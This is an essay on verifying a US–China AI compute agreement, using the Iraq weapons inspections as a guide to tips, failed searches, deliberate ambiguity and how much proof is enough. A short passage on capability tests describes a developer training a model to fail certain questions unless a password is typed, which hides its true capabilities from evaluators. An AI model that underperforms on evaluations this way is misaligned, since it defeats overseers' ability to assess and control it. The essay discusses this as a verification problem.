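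Inspectors could also interview staff during these visits. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, or asking them for information that should match it. The Amman interview suggests the second method is better. For example, an inspector should ask an engineer how many chips a project used before mentioning the declared number.

Scher also suggests lie detectors as an extra check, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. Suppose a test caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 20% of honest people. If inspectors tested 5,000 researchers, five of whom were hiding something, the test would flag four of those five and 999 innocent people. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

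An easier measure would be for national leaders to declare publicly that secret AI work is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it, and that employees should report it. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all staff to report activities outside the agency's charter. The other country could see such an order, but it might achieve little by itself. Many of Saddam's officials did not believe his orders to cooperate.

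### How many people would know?

The more people work on a secret project, the more people might expose it. Baker and colleagues counted the people developers credited on several models. If each person has the same independent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is simple to calculate. The two reporting rates and the automated team below are invented.

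| Project | People | At least one report if 1 in 200 would report | At least one report if 1 in 1,000 would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, all contributors | 1,254 | Over 99% | 71% |
| Llama 3, all contributors | 529 | 93% | 41% |
| GPT-4, all contributors | 287 | 76% | 25% |
| GPT-4, core contributors | 85 | 35% | 8% |
| A heavily automated team | 20 | 10% | 2% |

The Iraqi record suggests that even the lower rate may be too high for a police state. Iraq's secret nuclear programme employed about 27,000 people, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about 27 reports a year. Western governments evidently received far fewer, since they missed most of the programme until 1991. People who work on secret projects also don't decide independently whether to report. Governments choose them for their loyalty and watch them, and the workers see what happens to colleagues who talk.

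Automated research would make the problem worse. AI companies are trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, and Scher expects AI to be doing a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few or no human researchers. Some experiments need very few chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to devise about half of the innovations in two leading models.

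Other people would still know something, because someone has to build the data centre, supply its electricity, buy the chips, guard the doors and approve the spending. An electrician could tell inspectors about an undeclared building full of AI chips, but probably wouldn't know whether a declared data centre was running a forbidden experiment. As automation spreads, human sources may therefore remain useful for finding hidden clusters but become much less useful for checking what known ones do.

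Baker and colleagues mention that AI systems could act as whistleblowers. Governments could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheat could remove this training, but the people who removed it would then be potential witnesses. Inspectors would have to be careful about how they counted such reports, because copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake. Reports from a thousand copies might be little more evidence than a report from one.

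Human whistleblowers may also be too slow. At least two-thirds of those in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but half of them first told someone inside their own organisation. Continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years where the duration was known. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in a month. A whistleblower would be more likely to expose the cluster after its first run than to stop that run, although fear of exposure might deter some governments from building one.

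### Taking tips without taking orders

An inspectorate with no spies of its own has to get secret intelligence from governments that have their own interests. According to Tucker, UNSCOM sent copies of Iraq's first declarations to about 60 governments for comment. A few replied with satellite photographs, drawings based on them, defectors' reports and descriptions of what secret weapons work looks like. Their intelligence services worried that UNSCOM would give away their sources, but several governments decided helping the inspectors was worth the risk.

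UNSCOM gradually became less dependent on national intelligence agencies. It set up an assessment unit in New York that compared intelligence with inspectors' findings and suppliers' records, and by 1996 this unit was choosing most of the sites for surprise visits. UNSCOM also told inspectors not to take instructions from any government. Tucker, a former inspector, thought that national loyalties still influenced many of his colleagues, perhaps without their noticing. The United States still collected its own intelligence through UNSCOM despite these measures.

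Blix tried to separate UNMOVIC more clearly from intelligence agencies. It accepted their tips and training but remained independent of them. An AI inspectorate could make this separation a formal rule, under which governments would send it information about possible violations and receive only a finding on compliance. The inspectorate could not then work like the technical body in the MIRI draft, which has to give Washington and Beijing everything it learns.

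The inspectorate would also need to see the evidence behind a tip. The IAEA could show that the Niger letters were forged because it eventually received the letters themselves. If it had received only a summary stating that Iraq had bought uranium, it would have had nothing to test. Governments will often refuse to identify a human source, but they could at least say whether the source saw the activity or only heard about it, and what the source hoped to gain.

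Duplicate sources are harder to spot when every agency hides its informants' names, so two governments might unknowingly rely on the same engineer. Each government could give the inspectorate's senior analyst a sealed file containing a few details that identify its source, to be opened only if the governments' reports agreed suspiciously well. Intelligence services would dislike even this limited disclosure, and some might withhold their tips instead. The inspectorate could also record how often each government's tips had proved correct, and give less weight to tips from governments with a poor record.

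If the United States and China verify each other directly, there may be no neutral analyst to do this work. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country with weak intelligence services could rely on each rival to watch the other. Each rival's agencies would certainly look hard for the other's violations, but they could also be wrong, as the United States was when it believed Iraq had laboratories that did not exist. A third country should take an accusation more seriously if the accuser lets others examine the evidence. When a government cannot do that without exposing a source, it could use one of its fixed yearly visits to check the site before accusing anyone.

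## Deciding that a prohibited capability is absent

By March 2003, inspectors had checked Iraq's declarations, searched hundreds of sites and followed up tips from several governments, and they had found very little. They then had to tell the Security Council what that meant. Inspectors would find empty warehouses whether a country had disarmed or had moved its weapons elsewhere.

### Four claims that people ran together

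When politicians asked whether Iraq had disarmed, they combined four separate questions, and evidence about one often had little bearing on the others.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Why doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons remain | Material balances, remains of destroyed weapons, searches of depots, witnesses | Small stocks are easy to hide and old records have gaps |
| No production is under way | Visits to factories, cameras, chemical samples, purchase records | There may be a factory that nobody knows about |
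| Production could not restart quickly | The state of the equipment, stocks of ingredients, imports, what the trained staff now do | Much civilian equipment can also make weapons |
| The government does not intend to restart | Orders, budgets, private conversations | Inspectors seldom see these, and leaders change their minds |

A government may own old shells that its officers have forgotten but not be making new ones. Another may own no weapons but be a few months from producing them.

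In January 2003, Blix put three questions to the UN Security Council: how much Iraq had kept from before 1991, what it had made or bought since inspectors left in 1998, and how to stop it from making more (Blix 2003, *An Update on Inspection*). He did not ask what Saddam intended, which no site visit could have settled. He did compare Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors because it wanted people to believe it. Blix thought that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament. A government in South Africa's position volunteers evidence on all four claims.

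### UNMOVIC's results

Iraq's declaration of December 2002 was its best chance to answer questions about the past. Some of the 12,000 pages had useful new material on missile and biotechnology work since 1998, but most reprinted older documents. Blix thought Iraq had left out the 650 kilograms of growth media on purpose, because someone had removed the table listing them from a 1999 paper and renumbered the pages.

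Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it had given no notice of any of its first 550 or so inspections, that Iraq had nearly always let the teams in promptly, and that inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. UNSCOM had rarely been able to report the same about its own inspections.

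UNMOVIC's one large finding concerned a weapon that Iraq had declared. The Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometres in a test, 33 more than the Security Council allowed. Iraq argued that the missile was within the limit, but a panel of experts disagreed, and Iraq agreed to destroy it. Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) reports that 50 of the 75 missiles Iraq said it had deployed had been destroyed when inspectors left. Half of the warheads and 98% of the engines were still intact. The United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) puts the number of missiles destroyed at about 70, perhaps because it includes training missiles and others that Iraq had not deployed.

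Inspectors made only minor chemical and biological finds: 14 empty rocket warheads, a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard agent, part of a cluster weapon, and fuel tanks modified so that they might spray chemical or biological agents. At the site where Iraq said it had destroyed its biological bombs, old and new excavations accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs. The liquid in two of them tested positive for anthrax. This evidence supported Iraq's account of the bombs, but it could not show how much anthrax Iraq had made.

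Even the warheads were hard to interpret. Iraq called them an oversight from 1991, but the first ones found were in a fairly new bunker, so somebody must have moved them there in recent years. Blix told the Council that they might be leftovers or the tip of an iceberg. In a June interview with Arms Control Today, he leaned slightly towards leftovers.

The best remaining witnesses were probably the people who had destroyed the weapons in 1991. Iraq supplied many of their names only in the last weeks of inspections, and UNMOVIC left before it could speak to more than a handful of these witnesses. It had asked for 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists and obtained 14.

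Iraqi officials wanted the Council to presume them innocent unless inspectors found evidence against them. In January Blix refused to presume either guilt or innocence, because "presumptions do not solve the problem". In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) told the Council on 7 March that inspectors had so far found no mobile or underground weapons facilities, even after using ground-penetrating radar at several places. He thought the key remaining tasks would take months and that long-term monitoring would follow. He said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

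In June, after the invasion, Blix gave the Council a final summary. Apart from the missiles, UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its weapons programmes, and no significant quantities of banned items. But the long list of unaccounted-for items had not become any shorter. He warned that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" merely because nobody could account for it.

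The list stayed the same length because most of it concerned the past. The Council mostly wanted to know about old stocks, but UNMOVIC was collecting its strongest evidence on current production. Inspectors who visited a factory in 2003 could learn a good deal about what it was making then, but almost nothing about what had happened to a pile of bombs in 1991.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

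The Iraq Survey Group, whose final report Duelfer wrote, could question captured officials and read their files. It could also enter almost any building until the insurgency made travel too dangerous.

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared stocks of chemical weapons in 1991. It found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions, and no evidence that Iraq had kept any of its imported long-range missiles or their variants. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Duelfer told the US Senate that he could not completely rule out hidden leftovers or transfers to another country, but that he judged Iraq had kept no stocks.

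The findings on production were similar. The Group found no sign that Iraq had restarted the nuclear weapons programme it ended in 1991. The UN had destroyed the last biological weapons plant in 1996. The Group also found no credible indication that Iraq had resumed making chemical munitions.

Iraq's ability to restart was a more complicated matter. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a 2004 set of the Group's key findings, estimates that Iraq raised more than $11 billion outside UN controls between the early 1990s and the invasion. It spent some of the money on equipment with both civilian and military uses. Missile work was the most advanced because the UN allowed short-range missiles, which let Iraq keep its engineers together. The work sped up after inspectors left in 1998. The Group found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and for a cruise missile,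 none of which had reached production.

The Group concluded that Saddam intended to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered, mainly because of Iran. He was most interested in missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. But he had no written plan and no staff to prepare one, so the Group relied on what his lieutenants had understood from years of working with him and from a few things he had said. Many of these men were prisoners who feared prosecution, and some blamed people who were dead or had fled.

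The Iraq Survey Group (2004) told its analysts not to expect documents recording Saddam's decisions, because he did not govern that way, and called their absence "not meaningful one way or the other". That is slightly too strong, because if finding a written order to restart would have strengthened the case for intent, not finding one after a long search must weaken it, even if only a little in a government that wrote down few such orders. The finding on intent is plausible, but much less evidence supports it than supports the finding on stocks.

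### How much a failed search proves

Bayes' rule, the rule for weighing tips, also applies to searches that find nothing. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a country has a hidden programme, and each search has a 20% chance of finding it if it exists. A search will then find nothing 80% of the time if the programme exists, and every time if it does not. One failed search therefore lowers the odds that the programme exists from 1:1 to 0.8:1, which is a 44% chance. After ten failed searches the chance is 10%, and after twenty it is about 1%.

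This assumes that each search has a fresh chance of success. In practice, searches often share a weakness. If the programme is underground and inspectors visit only buildings above ground, the twentieth visit is as useless as the first. Let b be the chance that the programme, if it exists, lies in a blind spot that all the searches share. Let d be the chance that one search finds a programme outside the blind spot. The chance that n searches all miss an existing programme is then

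m = b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n

and if p is the belief that inspectors started with,

Belief after n failed searches = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The next table uses a starting belief of 50% and a 20% chance of success for each search. All these numbers are invented.

| Failed searches | No blind spot | 10% chance of a blind spot | 30% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 45% | 46% |
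| 5 | 25% | 28% | 35% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 24% |
| No limit | Falls towards 0% | Never below 9% | Never below 23% |

In the last column, twenty more searches of the same kind would reduce the belief only from 24% to 23%. A single search by a different method, with a 50% chance of finding whatever is in the blind spot, would reduce it from 24% to 14%. Inspectors who have already searched a lot should therefore spend their money on different methods.

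The starting belief matters just as much. After the same twenty searches, with a 30% chance of a blind spot, an official who began 90% sure of a hidden programme would still be 73% sure, while one who began 10% sure would be about 3% sure. They could agree on every fact about the inspections and still disagree about whether the country was armed, as happened in the Security Council in early 2003.

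UNMOVIC's 731 inspections were not independent searches. Many were return visits, and only about a fifth of the sites were new. Intelligence agencies suggested many of the sites, largely from satellite images and defectors' stories. If the agencies had no idea where a programme was, their tips would not lead to it, however many inspectors followed up. Inspectors were most likely to miss mobile and underground facilities.

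But the failed tips should have worried the agencies more than they apparently did. If Iraq had weapons, a site named in a confident tip was likely to contain them, so finding nothing there should have lowered the agencies' confidence more than finding nothing at a randomly chosen site. Iraq might have moved weapons just in time once or twice, but if officials explain every empty site this way, no inspection can count as evidence against the existence of a weapons programme.

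The Iraq Survey Group reduced the doubt because its staff could question the people who would have run a hidden programme. Duelfer thought any programme discovered later would most likely be biological, since such work needs only small facilities, but he also thought somebody would probably have mentioned it.

The estimated chance that a prohibited programme exists should also rise again when inspections stop. Suppose inspectors were 95% sure in December 1998 that Iraq had no active programme, and thought there was a 10% chance each year that it would start one. After four years without inspections, the chance of a programme would be about 38%. A reasonable person could therefore have been fairly confident in 1998 that Iraq had no programme and quite unsure in 2002, without any new evidence against Iraq.

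### How much proof is enough?

Ritter argued in 2000 that the Security Council had set the wrong test. Resolution 687 required the removal of every banned weapon and component, so inspectors could not find Iraq in compliance while any item was unaccounted for. Ritter called this quantitative disarmament. He wanted the Council to require qualitative disarmament instead, under which Iraq would comply once it no longer had a meaningful ability to make or use such weapons. He thought inspectors could have found that Iraq met that standard as early as 1997.

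Ritter's argument is strongest on chemical weapons. In 1998 an internal UNSCOM paper listed ways in which Iraq might hide a chemical weapons programme. It could scatter equipment among civilian factories, move empty munitions in trucks, and microfilm the documents it needed to fit in a briefcase. Ritter answered that these pieces were useless until someone put them together. A worthwhile production run needed several hundred tons of ingredients, and the equipment had to be connected in a particular way that inspectors would recognise. If inspectors could watch the places where Iraq might assemble a plant, they did not have to find every piece of hidden equipment.

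UNSCOM had done this kind of monitoring from 1994 to 1998. For biological weapons alone, it watched dozens of sites, including vaccine laboratories, breweries and animal-feed plants, and found no meaningful sign that Iraq was restarting its programme. It also discovered secret Iraqi deals for missile technology in Russia, Ukraine and Romania before they were complete. Ritter proposed that such monitoring continue indefinitely and that the Council lift sanctions in return.

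Ritter was right about stocks and production, but his missile forecast was less accurate. He quoted a British expert who had predicted in 1996 that, unless its technology improved sharply, Iraq would need many years to build a missile with the range, payload and accuracy to threaten even its neighbours. By 2002 Iraq had given its army two types of missile that had flown more than 150 kilometres in tests, one of which used smuggled engines. They may not have been accurate enough to pose much of a threat. Still, a country's ability to restart can change quickly once monitoring stops, and Ritter admitted that nobody knew what Iraq had done since 1998.

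A qualitative test also requires someone to decide what is meaningful. Ritter dismissed the few hundred missing mustard shells, but a few hundred litres of anthrax might be meaningful. A cheat who knew the tolerance could also stay just below it.

The inspectors had not verified before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, though many people concluded after the invasion that they had. Blix said there would always be a "residue of uncertainty" and that UNMOVIC had still been relatively far from reducing its doubts to that minimum. UNMOVIC came close to asserting that Iraq still had anthrax, and held back only because Blix found the evidence not quite compelling. If Iraq had buried a few dozen shells in the desert, UNMOVIC would probably have written much the same reports.

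Governments that wrongly believe inspectors proved Iraq had no prohibited weapons may expect inspectors to do the same elsewhere, and then treat a lack of findings as proof that nothing is there, as many people did with Iraq's nuclear sites before 1991. The inspections did provide good evidence that Iraq had no large active programme, and the inspectors' presence made starting one riskier. Together, these were a strong argument for continuing the inspections, even though they had not proved that every weapon was gone.

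Technical experts cannot decide by themselves how much doubt is acceptable, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. Opponents and supporters of the ban both used real science, but their politics determined how much doubt they would accept. Opponents assumed that muffling a test would be easy and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

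Daley expects the same argument over a compute threshold. Governments will have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. Some objections will expose real flaws, but others will come from people who want the agreement to fail and present their demands as engineering requirements. To make this tactic harder, Daley suggests testing methods of evasion against scenarios that both sides have approved in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication.

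The United States and China should agree on how likely inspections must be to detect a violation, rather than on how confident each must be that the other is complying. That confidence depends partly on how likely each thinks the other is to cheat, and they will probably never agree on that. They have a better chance of agreeing on how well the inspections work. For example, they could require a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP within thirty days. Independent teams could test whether inspections meet that requirement by trying to hide such a run. Resolution 687 didn't set a required chance of detection, so each member of the Security Council could apply its own standard.

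### Why absence is harder to show for AI

For AI, the closest equivalent to the claim that no weapons remain is the claim that no copy of a forbidden model exists. Inspectors could almost never establish this. A model with 200 billion weights takes up about 400 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes, so it fits on a portable drive. Inspectors may watch a laboratory delete its copy, but they cannot count copies as UNSCOM counted missiles, because making another copy uses almost no resources.

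Running the model takes only a few chips. Eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold all of it, and Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep twice that many outside a monitored facility. Serving millions of users or running a huge team of AI agents would take far more hardware, so inspectors could rule out large-scale use of a forbidden model with much more confidence than its existence.

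Inspectors therefore need to catch a violation before training ends. Daley observes that a system that detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Inspectors who find a model a month late may never know how many copies they have missed, whereas UNSCOM could find a chemical stockpile years late and still burn it.

A prohibited AI program would be easier to restart than Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge after they lost their equipment, but rebuilding an enrichment plant would have taken years. An AI laboratory that stopped under an agreement would keep its staff, its code and probably its chips, since the same chips are used for permitted work. It might need only days to begin a prohibited run, and inspectors could not examine what its engineers know.

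Better algorithms can also make a finding of absence out of date. Suppose that training a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, and that the compute required halves every year (an invented rate). After about three years and four months, it would take only 10^24 FLOP. A country where inspectors had convincingly ruled out any hidden cluster big enough for the 10^25 FLOP run might then contain several big enough to train the same capability.

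Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into stopping the misuse of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. As a last resort, a verifier could switch off a known data centre or halt chip production, but it has no such option for chips that nobody has found. In the earlier table, smaller clusters correspond to a higher chance of a blind spot shared by all searches. If that chance rises from 10% to 30%, the verifier's belief that hidden chips exist cannot fall below 23%, up from 9%, however many searches find nothing.

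Some new capabilities do not require a new training run. Daley gives the example of reasoning models, which can do more when they use extra compute to work on a question. A laboratory could therefore comply with every limit on training and still gain a capability that negotiators had hoped to prevent.

Governments might try to test the models directly instead of counting compute. Inspectors would first have to know that they had the right model, because a host could hand over a weaker one. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research suggests running the tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents private. This environment could confirm that the weights being tested were identical to those the laboratory had trained or deployed. Current chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government.

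Even when evaluators test the right model, it can pass a safety test that it should fail. MIRI judges that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Evaluators know a model can design a working cyberattack if it does so in a test, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with those instructions, tools and time limits. Another user may find a better way to ask. A developer could also train the model to fail certain questions unless the user typed a password. Asking more questions in the same style would not reveal a capability that those questions miss, just as sending more inspectors to buildings above ground would not find an underground facility.

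Tests by several independent teams, some permitted to retrain the model, would miss fewer capabilities, if the host allowed that much access. For now, capability tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### Can inspectors count a general-purpose technology?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and reject the whole approach. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank on security, they argue that counting and capping suits weapons, while AI is a general technology like an industrial base. One model can write a legal brief in the morning, a fraudulent email at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing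 this argument, from a conversation with one of them.)

They are right about finished models. Counting chips cannot show what people ask a model to do, so an agreement banning particular uses would be very difficult to verify this way. But most proposals for compute limits concern training, which happens earlier and leaves more physical evidence. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many people or machines to coordinate it. Daley points out that it can also produce evidence before the model is finished.

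MIRI adds that the chips in a large training run need very fast connections to one another. This is similar to Ritter's argument about chemical equipment. A single chip shows little about its owner's plans, but inspectors can learn to recognise thousands of chips wired together for training, or forbid that arrangement by limiting the speed of the connections. The similarity will weaken if training spreads over many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume.

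Dodge and Hochberg also think China would sign an agreement and cheat while American companies obeyed the law. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools and access to foreign data centres. That policy also depends on knowing where the chips are. By their own account, this works badly now. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters identified at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

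These leaks are a problem for both export controls and treaties. Unlike export controls, though, a treaty might give inspectors the right to enter Chinese data centres and count what had arrived. Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would not honour that right, and they may be correct. But a refusal would itself be evidence, and Washington could keep its export controls while it found out whether China would comply.

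Daley accepts that training compute is only a warning sign and will not remain a good one forever. Even a successful inspection system could therefore support only a narrow finding. For example, inspectors might report that they had detected no undeclared training run above 10^25 FLOP since monitoring began, using methods that would have caught nine in ten such runs. That finding would not cover models trained earlier, copies kept on portable drives or anything a smaller run could produce, and the parties would have to renew it every few months.

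## Reading deliberate ambiguity and deciding whether to act

When inspectors can report only a narrow finding, governments have to decide what the remaining doubt means and whether to act on it. This is especially hard if the inspected state practices deliberate ambiguity, which means keeping others unsure whether it has a capability. Many people think Saddam Hussein refused to clear up doubts about his weapons to deter Iran from attacking, a strategy scholars call deterrence by doubt.

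### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

American troops captured Saddam in December 2003. George Piro, one of the FBI's few Arabic-speaking agents, led 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations with him from February to June 2004 (Battle 2009, *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*).

The conversation on 11 June is the main evidence for the bluff. In notes quoted in The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*, Piro wrote that the threat from Iran was "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to let inspectors return. Saddam worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation. He thought Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, according to CBS News. The FBI goes further in its summary, reporting that in the months before the war Saddam misled the world into believing he had weapons of mass destruction, because he feared another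 Iranian invasion.

The quoted notes don't quite support that summary. A government with a weakened army has good reason to keep foreigners out, whether or not it wants others to think it has chemical weapons. Saddam also let the inspectors back in and declared that he had no such weapons in the months before the war, which he would be unlikely to do if he were bluffing.

Saddam was also a prisoner who could expect a trial, and he may have said he was protecting Iraq from Iran because that is a more dignified motive than fearing for his own life. Piro sometimes suggested answers to him. emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) examines their exchange about whether Iraq would have rearmed. Saddam first said he would have sought a security agreement with the United States. Piro replied that Washington would probably have refused, and that Iraq would then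 have needed to rebuild its weapons programme. Saddam answered that Iraq "would have done what was necessary", which Duelfer treated as an admission.

An account of a prewar meeting is better evidence of deliberate ambiguity. In this account, Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because that might encourage an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites it as an example of deterrence by doubt. However, it came from Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid after al-Majid was captured, and the enemy in it was Israel, not Iran. The Iraq Survey Group found al-Majid talkative but evasive about chemical weapons.

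The Group found that Saddam wanted to rearm mainly because of Iran. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives in the 1980s and that missile attacks on Tehran had helped to end the war. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at a base of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group in Iraq. But no Iraqi decision-maker described Iran as an imminent threat between 1991 and 2003, and the army's chief of staff expected to notice any large Iranian mobilisation in advance. Tariq Aziz saw the inspectors as some protection, because he hoped that close UN monitoring would make other countries intervene if Iran attacked with chemical weapons.

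Saddam may also have meant the ambiguity for Iraqis. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake argues that Saddam wanted to deter Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority as well as Iran. The Shia had reason to be afraid, since Iraqi helicopters had bombed rebels with the nerve agent sarin in March 1991, although most of the bombs probably failed to work.

Iraq's behaviour changed so much over twelve years that one motive is unlikely to explain all of it.

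| Period | What Iraq did | Most likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to mid-1995 | Hid weapons, then hid the fact that it had destroyed them | Hope of saving the programmes, then fear of punishment for earlier lies |
| Mid-1995 to 1998 | Handed over documents but blocked visits to palaces and security offices | Saddam's personal security |
| 1998 to late 2002 | Kept inspectors out | Hiding weakness from Iran, and little need for inspectors as sanctions weakened |
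| Late 2002 to March 2003 | Readmitted inspectors and denied having weapons | Fear of invasion |

Deterrence by doubt fits the third period better than the others, but even there another explanation is strong. Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice by the end of 1999, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, so it had little to gain from inspectors. Deterrence by doubt was probably one of several motives, and it does not explain most of Iraq's obstruction.

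### The estimate of October 2002

American analysts mostly believed instead that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had weapons. In October 2002, before inspectors returned, the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. Senators had requested it, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most agencies thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also warned that Iraq hid its weapons efforts so well that they were seeing only part of them.

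With that assumption, the agencies could take even a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

In judging whether Iraq had chemical weapons, for example, analysts relied heavily on satellite pictures of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. They thought the trucks were decontamination vehicles, which would accompany chemical munitions, and concluded from an increase in sightings that Iraq was moving such munitions. The Robb-Silberman commission later pointed out that the United States had started photographing the depots more often, which could have produced the increase by itself. Trucks of this kind also had ordinary uses, such as fighting fires.

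The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the failure in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) and was fairly sympathetic to the analysts. Iraq had owned these weapons, used them and lied about them. It had then put up with years of sanctions that it could apparently have ended by cooperating. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro quote Jervis as writing that nobody at the time could have made a "responsible judgment" that the programmes had ceased.

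Jervis criticised the analysts for being far too certain and for not testing their inference. They seldom asked how a disarmed Iraq would behave, or what evidence would change their minds. They also gave too little weight to missing evidence, such as the absence of reports from people who would have worked in a large weapons programme.

A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how much the missing test mattered. Suppose analysts begin with a 50% belief that Iraq has weapons, and think an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time. If they assume a disarmed Iraq would obstruct only 30% of the time, seeing obstruction raises their belief to 76%. If they realise a disarmed Iraq would obstruct 80% of the time, because it worried about assassination and old lies, their belief rises only to 54%. The analysts knew a good deal about how an armed Iraq would behave, but the result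 depends just as much on how a disarmed Iraq would behave, which they had hardly considered.

When inspectors returned that November, the agencies had a chance to test their judgement. The inspectors were finding almost nothing, but the agencies did not produce a new estimate before the invasion.

### When refusing inspectors pays

Deterrence by doubt can be a sensible policy, even if Saddam was a poor example. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small state may secretly try to arm, and a big power may attack it. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never wants to attack, a hawk, who always does, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small state is probably unarmed. The small state does not know which type of leader it faces. The inspectors in the model never make mistakes.

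If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed state must fear opportunists as well as hawks, so it has a strong reason to arm. If the state refuses inspectors, opportunists cannot tell whether it is armed, and some hold back. The state gets part of the protection of a weapon without paying for one.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, armed and unarmed states both stay silent, so silence doesn't show whether a state has weapons. The model assumes that a few small states have reckless leaders who might pass weapons to terrorists, so a state that reveals a weapon risks looking reckless and provoking an attack. Without that risk, an armed state might be expected to show its weapons, and a refusal would reveal that a state had none.

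A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. The big power's leader has a 30% chance of being a dove, a 60% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk. An opportunist gains 4 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 6 by attacking an armed one, so holds back if the chance that the state is armed is above 40%. The small state loses 100 if it is attacked while unarmed and 20 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons programme lowers its payoff by 16 and succeeds half the time.

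| | Inspectors reveal everything | The small state refuses inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it starts a programme | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that it ends up armed | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if armed | 10% | 40% |
| Its expected loss, including the programme | 52 | 40 |

The second column shows the balance between states and opportunists, in which 80% of states start a programme and opportunists attack half the time. If no state armed, opportunists would always attack. If every state started a programme, half would end up armed, so opportunists would hold back and a programme would not be worth starting.

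Refusing inspections therefore helps the small state in this example, and it also leaves fewer states armed, which suits doves and hawks. Opportunists prefer inspections because they want to know whom they can safely attack. Baliga and Sjöström show that if weapons are costly enough, secrecy can reduce arming so much that even opportunists prefer it. If weapons cost so much that a state would not build them even under full inspection, the usual view is correct and the big power should want inspections.

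Secrecy also causes mistaken attacks. It raises an armed state's chance of being attacked from 10% to 40%, because opportunists who would have avoided the state can no longer tell that it is armed.

The model describes Saddam's view of Iran better than his view of the United States. Iran might have attacked a weak Iraq, whereas the United States attacked because it thought Iraq was armed and might help terrorists. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* fits Saddam's problem better. In that model, one enemy attacks if the state is weak and another attacks if the state is growing stronger, so whether ambiguity is wise depends on how aggressive each enemy is and how good its intelligence is. Doubt about Iraq's weapons protected it from Iran but put it in more danger from the United States, which was by far the greater threat after September 2001.

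### Attacking without clear evidence

*Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article by Debs and Monteiro, models the stronger state's decision about whether to attack. The weaker state decides in secret whether to start a nuclear programme. The weapons take time to arrive, so the stronger state can attack before they do, but it sees only unclear signs of what the weaker state has done.

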